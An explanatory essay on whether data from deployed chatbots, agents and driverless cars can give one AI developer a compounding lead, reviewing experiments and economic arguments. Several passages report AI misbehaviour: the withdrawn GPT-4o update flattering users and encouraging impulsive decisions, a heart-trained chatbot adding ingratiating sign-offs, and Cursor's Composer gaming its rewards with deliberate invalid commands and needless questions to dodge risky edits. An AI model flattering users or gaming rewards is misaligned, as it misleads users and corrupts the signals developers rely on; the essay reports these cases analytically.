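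Jin and colleagues also report that average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. This is the best sign in the paper of a gain in general ability, but the data came from simulated users, who pointed out the faulty steps in 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems. People had already marked those steps. Real users who ask a chatbot for help with a problem often can't tell which step is wrong.

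Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got less encouraging results from the same source. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on sets of 20,000 requests with answers written by a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. Some sets came from random conversations and others from conversations in which the user had complained. For the last row of the table, they also gave GPT-4o-mini the complaint. Of the two benchmarks, MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers, while WildBench uses longer and harder requests from real users.

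| Training data from WildChat | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Conversations with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, using the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training, training on the complaints gave the best scores on the short questions and the worst on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to guess at wishes people had not expressed, which helps when a question is vague but hurts when the instructions are already precise. Mistral gained far more from copying a stronger model's answers to random requests than from adding its users' complaints.

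The results might have been better with more accurate detection of users' complaints. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback, but about 39% of the messages it flagged in conversations they had labelled by hand contained none.

Praise was unreliable for a different reason. Users tended to praise the model when it complied with requests it should have refused, and some did so to coax it into further harmful answers. A developer that rewarded all praised answers would train the model to comply with such requests.

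Newer methods may help models learn more from the same conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes one that does not need a stronger model to write better answers. The researchers show the model a user's follow-up message and measure how this changes the probability of each word in its original answer. They then train the model to reproduce the changed probabilities without seeing the follow-up. With WildChat data, this improved scores on standard tests of following instructions and did not reduce other abilities. That is better than Liu and colleagues' result, but it does not show that the method improves those other abilities.

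### Training on a ranking site's prompts

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers care a lot about its rankings and receive many of the questions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 openly available models had received about 30% between them.

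To measure how much the data helped, the researchers trained three copies of a small model from Cohere, an AI company. Each copy trained for the same number of steps but with a different share of Arena data in its training set. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
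|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena data more than doubled the win rate on prompts like Arena's but did not improve the exam score. The gains in win rate also diminished, with the first 30% of Arena data adding 19 points and the next 40% adding only 7.

The data helped partly because people repeat questions. Of the prompts Cohere received from the site in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. Recent data therefore help predict next month's questions, much as last month's searches do for a search engine.

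MMLU is a demanding test of whether the gain was general, because models rarely learn many new facts this late in training. The Arena data might have improved other skills that MMLU doesn't measure. An AI judge, not the site's voters, determined the win rates. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site and had questioned how often its model appeared there. Still, the three copies differed only in their training data, so this is good evidence that the Arena data helped with the kind of prompt used on the site.

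### Live tests at Meta

None of those experiments involved a developer improving a product and then collecting new data from its users. A study by Nie and colleagues comes closer. Meta produced 15 generations of its character model and released eight of them to the public, collecting new conversations each time. In week-long randomised tests, seven of the eight increased how much people used the characters. The largest gains were 8.8% in what Meta calls the breadth of engagement and 19.4% in its depth. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

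This shows that the whole process can work, but not how much of the improvement came from users. Meta relied mainly on the judgements of trained annotators because it found users' behaviour too noisy, even after extensive filtering. It tried five user signals and kept only two, whether people continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs-up, which it used to select training examples. The team also added image generation, which contributed significantly to engagement. To isolate the effect of deployment data, Meta would have had to train a version without it. No leading developer appears to have published that comparison for its main model.

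Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a user signal more directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. People who chat with Meta AI can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. Collecting 100,000 different hearts would take around 100 million messages, so a small developer could not easily copy this approach.

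They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to winning hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users |
|---|---|
| 0 | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

The reward model clearly captured something about what makes people press the heart button. But scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions trained to earn hearts, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. When the researchers gave hearts more weight, the model learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often give hearts when they say goodbye.

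The gain in hearts is also weak evidence that the chatbot would win users. If people initially gave 10 hearts per 10,000 messages, a 28% increase would add about three, or 0.03 percentage points. Han and colleagues found that a rise of 10 percentage points in a new user's rate of giving hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Even if hearts caused people to stay, a rise of 0.03 percentage points would increase those odds by only about 0.02%.

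### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly because of what the model had learned from users. OpenAI had finished releasing the update on 25 April. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

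In an update to GPT‑4o, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, this and other changes, including fresher data and better use of memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed, and outsiders cannot test the company's account. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that the update gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

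Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI relied on the trial and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

A larger trial would probably not have helped. Suppose an honest answer helps 70% of people and gets a thumbs-up from 70%. A flattering answer helps only 60%, but the flattery adds 15 points to its approval, so 75% give it a thumbs-up. With 100 ratings of each answer, the 5-point difference in approval has a typical error of about 6 points, so the honest answer will still get the higher approval rating about one time in five. With 10,000 ratings of each, the typical error falls to 0.6 points, and the flattering answer will get the higher rating practically every time.

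More ratings remove the random error but not the 15 points of bias, so the developer becomes more certain of the wrong answer. Testing the finished model on users won't reveal the mistake if their reactions have the same bias as the training ratings.

Correcting a bias takes a different kind of information. Google could adjust for people's habit of clicking the top link because it knew where each link had appeared. A chatbot developer can adjust for flattery only if it measures flattery separately, and OpenAI had no such test in its release process at the time. The company has since said that it would add one, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and block releases over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good. If a developer corrects such biases well, its user data become more valuable because of the extra measurement, not because it has more users.

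### Police cameras in China

A rival can replace chat data fairly easily by giving away a chatbot or paying annotators, but video of millions of people walking down the street is much harder to get. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studied Chinese facial-recognition firms that gained access to such video by working for police departments and other public security agencies.

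The researchers linked government contracts to the software each firm registered. They called a contract data-rich if the agency's area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. They then compared how software output changed after a firm's first contract in the two groups. Firms in both groups had won security contracts, so the comparison removes much of the benefit of having the government as a customer.

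| Extra products over three years | Firms with data-scarce contracts | Additional effect of a data-rich contract |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Government software | 5.6 | 2.9 |

The additional 1.9 commercial products equal 20.2% of what firms had produced before their contracts, with a margin of error of about 1.1 products. This suggests that data from one customer can help a firm serve very different ones. For example, a firm could adapt software that tracks suspects to track shoppers in a store. But most of the growth in commercial software also occurred at firms whose contracts came with less data.

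Firms with data-rich contracts were older and better funded, so they might have grown faster anyway. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that these firms were growing faster before the contracts, and the result held when they allowed for firms' earlier output and funding, and for the size and tasks of the contracts. Another problem is harder to resolve, because they could count software releases but not measure how well the software recognised faces, and a firm can release more products without making any of them more accurate. Their method of sorting software by type of customer was also right only about 72% of the time.

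The data came from serving a customer, but unlike in web search, more customers did not necessarily mean more data. A firm with a single government contract in a city full of cameras could get more video than one with thousands of small customers. Because the government controls access to the video, it could also remove much of a leader's advantage by giving the same video to a rival.

### Miles on the road

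Driving is another area where data are expensive. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, to measure how its models improve as they get larger. The models predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians will move over the next 11 seconds. All the data came from human safety drivers, whom a rival with enough money could also hire. The study excluded driving done by Waymo's software, although people often cite Waymo as a company whose service produces its own training data.

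The researchers describe the model's error with this equation:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the size of the model and *D* the number of training examples. *E* is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, because nobody can predict perfectly what other drivers will do. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants.

The square-root law corresponds to a *β* of 0.5. At that value, if two firms with equally large models both increase their data a hundredfold, the gap between them shrinks by 90%. With a *β* of 0.1, it shrinks by only 37%.

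Waymo trained 84 models and found that the error fell steadily as it used more computing power, with signs of levelling off at the largest amounts. This could mean that the models were approaching *E*, but Baniodeh and colleagues think the limited dataset and simplified inputs may explain it better. In simulated driving, larger models also caused fewer collisions and drove more like people. The fall in error reflects the combined effect of more computing power, larger models and more data. For each tenfold increase in computing power, the best results came from making the model about 4.3 times as large and using about 2.8 times as many examples, so more data alone would have achieved less.

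Some driving data may be easier to replace than they seem. Waymo's researchers trained models only on the movements of other road users, then used them to predict how Waymo's own car would move. Ten miles of this observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. A company could therefore collect training data from the traffic around any car with good enough sensors, although Waymo tested this only with sensors and streets that its models had been trained on.

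*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that the benefit of more data can level off much earlier. The researchers trained a model to imitate human drivers and tested it in a simulator on new scenes. Its performance on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and progressing towards the destination stopped improving much after about 20,000 training scenes. Waymo's dataset contains almost 60 million half-minute segments, roughly 3,000 times as many. The point at which more data stops helping much evidently depends on the model and on how hard the test is, so neither study shows how much data a safe driverless car needs.

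Average scores also obscure performance in the cases that matter most. Most driving is uneventful, such as going straight, and another thousand miles of it improves a model very little. Baniodeh and colleagues cite earlier work by Zheng and others that found large gains from including more unusual situations. A bigger fleet encounters more of these, just as a bigger search engine receives more rare queries. But except when something goes wrong, miles from a working taxi service mostly record what the software can already do, so they may be less useful than the same number of miles from a skilled human driver.

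## Whether deployment data could give an AI developer a compounding lead

A driverless taxi's records mostly help its developer build better driverless taxis. AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on a computer, could learn from far more varied work. One copy of an agent might keep a shop's accounts while another fixes a bank's software, and if the developer could combine what they learned, every copy would get better at both.

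### One model in every job

The best-known version of this argument comes from a June 2025 essay by Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He starts by saying that language models lacked continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience after release. Patel's human editors have become very good by noticing small things about what his audience likes. A model can pick up his preferences halfway through an essay they are writing together, but it loses them when the session ends. He compares this to a saxophone class in which each student leaves after the first mistake and the next one gets only the teacher's written notes.

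If developers solve this problem, Patel expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Companies would put copies of a model to work across the economy, and the copies could pool what they learned, which human workers can't do. He thinks such a model might become superintelligent quite quickly even without further improvements to its algorithms. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job on the spot as well as a person does.

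Patel put the competitive version of the argument to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The developer with the best model would get the most deployment, learn the most from it and pull further ahead. Nadella agreed that it would be "game set match" if a single model were the most widely deployed, received all the data and learned continually. But he didn't expect this to happen, because customers already use several models, much as they use several kinds of database. He expected network effects from data in some fields and countries, but not in all of them at once.

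Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also doubts that deployment will favour one developer for long. He predicts that continual learning will arrive in stages. One company will release a partial version, and the others will work out how it did so and soon have their own. He does believe that deployment will make AI much more capable, but evidence for that is easy to mistake for evidence that one developer will keep its lead.

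### Research or experience

Other people expect rapid progress to come from AI systems that do AI research, with each generation of models helping to design a better one. Usage data would then matter much less, because the work that speeds up progress would happen inside the company.

Patel finds it implausible that automated researchers could work out how to make AI learn from experience. People have failed to do so for decades, and the automated researchers would themselves lack a learning ability that children have. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, replied to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the automated researchers would only need to speed up ordinary research. If they wrote all the code and helped interpret experiments, they might cut the time needed to solve continual learning from 5–15 years to 1–3.

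Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with Patel about how far models are from learning on the job. In his reply to the June essay, he argues that people learn mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he regards these as differences of degree. He expects developers to automate AI research before their models can learn from as little experience as the best human workers need.

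Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* also emphasises deployment, but for a different reason. Research and development has accounted for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, so Epoch AI expects most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary work. It also doubts that automated researchers would speed up AI progress dramatically, because they would still need computing power for experiments.

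How much that matters depends on how easily researchers can substitute for computers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, and Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, and researchers and computers had equal weight, even an unlimited number of automated researchers would speed up research only about fivefold with a fixed stock of computers.

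Epoch AI expects progress to come mainly from building more computing power, so its article does not support the idea of a data loop, in which experience makes models better.

Evidence for the research view has grown since 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' success rate on a test of reproducing research results rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributes 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself.

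Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers became more productive would also want to give them more computers. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Doubling the labour alone raises the rate of progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles the rate. Outsiders can't easily determine the split. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even the lower estimate is a large effect, and nobody seems to have published anything comparable for deployment data.

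The two sources of progress could also reinforce each other, since automated researchers might invent the learning method that makes experience valuable. The *AI 2027* writer suggests that a large group of agents could spot a skill it lacked, collect data on it and build its own training exercises. Even if the agents needed a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn the skill, tens of thousands of copies could gather it quickly. He excludes skills such as winning a war, which the copies could not practise in parallel.

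Deployment also brings in money for research, much as Varian said Google's customers do. A developer with more revenue can buy more computers and run more experiments, even if it keeps no customer data.

### Six conditions

Deployment data would give one developer a compounding lead if all of these were true:

1. Deployment yields data that rivals can't get.
2. The data raise general capability, beyond the kinds of request that customers already make.
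3. Returns stay high at a very large scale.
4. The gains outlast each generation of models.
5. Better models win more use.
6. Rivals can't copy the gains or find a substitute for the data.

The market for coding assistants provides a rough test. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had no close competitor when it was earning about $500 million a year. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst who took part in the Nadella interview, estimated that within a year the market had grown about tenfold and Copilot's share had fallen from well over half to under a quarter. Copilot presumably began with far more usage data than any rival, but the data didn't protect its market share.

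However, a firm can have data without learning much from them. Copilot ran on other companies' models, and neither man said how much its users' data had improved those models. The episode is good evidence that having the most users isn't enough. It is weaker evidence about a developer that trains its own model on everything its users do.

### What a task record adds to a click

A click on a search result shows which of ten links a user preferred. The record of an AI agent fixing a software bug can include the request, the files the agent opened, the commands it ran, the error messages, and whether the programmer kept the result, so it can show where the work went wrong as well as whether it succeeded. Some of the skills involved, such as reading an error message or checking a calculation, are useful in thousands of other tasks, whereas a click on a page about televisions is much less likely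 to help with a question about tax.

In the chatbot experiments, learning from users helped mainly with the kinds of request those users made. People who think deployment data could give a developer a compounding lead can fairly reply that complaints about chat answers are a poor substitute for records of completed work.

Cursor, a coding assistant that SpaceX has since bought and renamed, has tried to use such records to improve its Composer model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects users' responses to the model, turns them into rewards and adjusts the model. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In randomised tests with users, this training made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less likely.

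These gains are real but small, and they are in the same product that supplied the data. Jackson and colleagues also tested each version on other coding problems, but only to check that it hadn't become much worse. They found the signal from users so noisy that they needed large batches of data to make any progress, which would favour a developer with many users.

The model also learned to game the rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at the task. Later it began asking users unnecessary questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The engineers caught both problems and changed the reward. More usage would not have fixed either problem, just as more thumbs-up ratings would not have stopped GPT-4o from flattering people.

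Programming is also unusually easy to grade, because code either runs or fails. But if sales fall after an agent writes a marketing plan, the plan may have been bad or a competitor may have cut its prices, and most customers will never tell the developer what happened.

As agents take on longer jobs, each user provides fewer results to learn from. An agent doing one-hour tasks can produce 40 results in a working week, but an agent that spends the week on a single project produces only one. Jackson and colleagues expect the rarer feedback to be clearer, because the user judges a finished piece of work. Still, the developer has to work out which of the agent's hundreds of decisions that week made the result good or bad.

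### Learning that stays with one customer

Patel's own account of why human workers are valuable weakens the case for pooling. He argues that most jobs consist of small judgements that differ between companies and even from one day to the next. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, given her lab's particular way of preparing slides.

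An agent that learned one lab's habits would become more useful to that lab, but might be no better at another that prepares its slides differently. This within-user learning helps the developer keep existing customers but not attract new ones. The more a job depends on local knowledge, the less its records can contribute to a data network effect.

Some of what an agent learns in one lab would surely transfer to others. An agent that has adapted to a hundred labs may adapt to the next one faster, and a developer could train it to do so. But the best records for such training come from inside companies, whose contracts often restrict how the developer may use those records.

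### The millionth consultant

Patel also expects returns from deployment to diminish. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, and the next thousand would learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed.

In the Cliqz study, extra data still helped with rare queries after it had stopped helping with popular ones. Data from AI agents' work may follow the same pattern. Suppose a particular tax problem comes up once in every million accounting jobs. A developer whose agents do 100,000 such jobs a day will see it about every ten days, while a rival with a tenth as many jobs will see it about every 100 days. If most of an accountant's value lies in handling thousands of different problems like this, a developer would still gain a lot of useful data from its millionth agent.

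But human accountants also handle problems they have never seen, by reasoning from the tax code and similar cases. A model that could do the same would need few examples of each rare problem, just as Google's RankEmbed needed far fewer clicks than systems that memorised clicks. The value of scale therefore depends on how often solving a rare problem requires experience of that exact problem. Nobody appears to have measured this for AI agents, and it probably differs a lot between fields such as law and plumbing.

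### After the next model

Developers replace their models every few months, so it matters whether what one model learned can benefit the next. A developer that keeps its task records can train the new model on them. Some records will still be useful, such as the correct solution to a difficult bug, but others will show the old model making mistakes that the new one doesn't make.

Cursor's method depends heavily on fresh data. Jackson and colleagues try to train each version only on user responses to that version, because older data make training harder and can push the model's habits too far. Last year's responses are of little use for this kind of learning, so the advantage would again come from having more users now rather than from starting earlier.

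### Copies and substitutes

A rival may not need a developer's user data if it can distill the developer's model, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. The rival's model can then acquire some of the skills that the original learned from millions of users. Nadella warned that a company can spend heavily on a great model and still be "one copy away" from seeing it become a commodity.

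Even slow copying by rivals limits a lead. Suppose deployment data add 2 points a year to a developer's lead, and rivals close half of that lead each year by copying. The lead is 2 points after one year, then 3, then 3.5, and it never passes 4. Without copying, it would reach 20 points in ten years.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the computing power needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power for training could reach the leader's present level in seven to ten months. The estimate covers every way of catching up, so it doesn't show how much came from distillation.

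Distillation is limited because a rival can copy answers only to the questions it asks, and it may not know which rare problems the leader has learned to solve. The leader can also restrict access to its model or keep its best one for internal use. Copying would then take longer or miss the skills that came from long experience.

Developers that lack user data can also train models on synthetic tasks. They can build an imitation office or software project, let the model practise there and grade the results automatically. Patel notes that a supply chain of companies now sells such tasks, so a rival with money but few users can buy them. Cursor has a large stream of user data but still trains Composer mainly in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues find that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it, so real users probably remain most valuable for learning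 what people want.

By combining these methods, Cursor has nearly matched competitors' models on its own benchmark. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, another company's open model, and trained it further on code and in an environment that closely imitated Cursor's product. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% on Cursor's benchmark, compared with 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. Composer 2.5 also cost about a tenth as much per task as Claude.

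Cursor designed that benchmark around its own users' work, so the comparison favors its model. The result still suggests that a company can nearly match the leading developers in one field without building its own base model. It doesn't show how much user data helped, because Cursor also used a lot of synthetic data. The Decoder reported that Cursor then began training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the computing power. That investment suggests Cursor didn't think its user data could make up for a weaker base model.

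### A tenfold lead in usage

Suppose every tenfold increase in the task records a developer collects raises its agent's success rate on a fixed set of office tasks by 4 percentage points, which is a logarithmic learning curve. A developer with 10 billion records would then be 4 points ahead of a rival with 1 billion.

If both developers collect ten times as many records, the leader is still 4 points ahead. Its lead can grow if its usage rises relative to its rival's, for instance because it takes the rival's customers, or if learning in some tasks speeds up learning in others. To illustrate the second case, suppose each tenfold increase adds one point more than the last, so that the leader's next increase adds 5 points and the one after that adds 6. If the leader stays one tenfold increase ahead, its lead grows from 4 points to 5, and then to 6.

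| Growth in the rival's records | Ratio stays at 10 | Ratio doubles each time | Ratio stays at 10, but each step is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Tenfold | 4 points | 5.2 points | 5 points |
| Hundredfold | 4 points | 6.4 points | 6 points |

As the ratio of the leader's data to its rival's rises, the size of the market soon limits how many users the leader can add. If these are the only two developers and records reflect their current use, the leader has 91% of the market at a ratio of 10 and 98% at a ratio of 40. Between those two ratios the leader gains few users, and the ratio rises mainly because the rival loses most of its data.

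The last column is the better case for a compounding lead, because no customer has to switch. It can hold even with steeply diminishing returns to each record, since the leader needs ten times as many records to gain 5 points instead of 4. Broad deployment could matter more than a large number of similar tasks in this way. The Yahoo study found that one kind of data can make another more useful, but nobody has shown that the effect is strong enough in AI to make each step larger than the last.

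Even in that case, the rival would follow the same path. If usage grows tenfold every two years, the rival reaches the leader's present success rate in two years. On any fixed set of tasks, the leader's success rate must also level off before 100%, which gives the rival a chance to close the gap.

### How strong the loop would have to be

For the lead to feed itself by attracting customers, the loop gain has to be at least one. On a logarithmic curve it is

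*g* = *r* × *k* / (2.3 × *s*)

Here *k* is the number of points that a tenfold increase in records adds to the success rate, *s* is the developer's market share in percentage points, and *r* is the market share it wins for each point of success rate. The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10.

With *k* at 4 and a market share of 30%, *r* would have to be about 17, meaning that an agent that succeeded one percentage point more often would have to win 17 more points of market share. In the Bing experiment, a point of click-through rate corresponded to about 0.22 points of market share. If AI customers were ten times as responsive, the loop gain would be about 0.13, and a developer that gained 10 points of market share for some other reason would end up with a gain of about 11.5 points.

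With customers that responsive, the loop gain would reach one only if each tenfold increase in records added about 31 percentage points to the success rate. That could happen at most three times, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. The formula also assumes that rivals can't copy any improvements. If they copied half of each improvement before it won any customers, the loop gain would halve.

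Customers of AI developers may well respond much more to differences between products than search engine users do. Businesses compare models on their own work and can save a lot of money by choosing well. Nadella described a setting in GitHub Copilot that automatically chooses a model for each task, so work could move to a better model without users changing their habits. Dylan Patel said OpenAI's revenue rose sharply once it had a coding model about as capable as Anthropic's.

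Responsive customers strengthen the loop, but they also make a lead less secure. If a small improvement can win a large part of the market, a rival with a better algorithm can take the leader's customers, and the new data they generate, within weeks, much as an entrant can in Hagiu and Wright's model. A strong loop would multiply any developer's advantage, whatever its source.

### What Kaplan's statement leaves open

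Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Deployment data might therefore seem to explain little of that growth.

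Kaplan, however, was comparing algorithms with computing power. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how much less computing power it takes to reach the same capability. A better model trained with the same computing power would therefore count as algorithmic progress even if the improvement came from a million excellent task records. *My picture of the present in AI* does treat spending on data as a separate contribution, and attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress to algorithms, but developers can spend money on data without using any from their customers.

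Task records would be most useful in reinforcement learning, and some of Kaplan's evidence concerns that stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan uses this rise to show how much reinforcement learning can add. Reinforcement learning needs tasks to practise on and a way to grade the results. These could come from customers, paid experts or simulations, and the scores don't show which Anthropic used.

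Past evidence is also a limited guide, because continual learning would change how much a model can learn from its experience. Better algorithms could make deployment data more valuable by letting a model learn from a problem it has seen only once, or less valuable by letting a small developer manage with very few records.

Finally, a minor source of progress can give a developer a lead if its rivals lack that source. Suppose every developer gains 20 points a year from algorithms that soon spread through the industry, and one gains another 2 from task records that nobody else has. That developer's entire lead comes from the records, even though algorithms account for 91% of its progress.

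Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many algorithms help more as training runs get larger. In his invented example, the same technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. A rival with less computing power would gain less from copying the technique, so the leader could keep an advantage from algorithms that everybody knew about.
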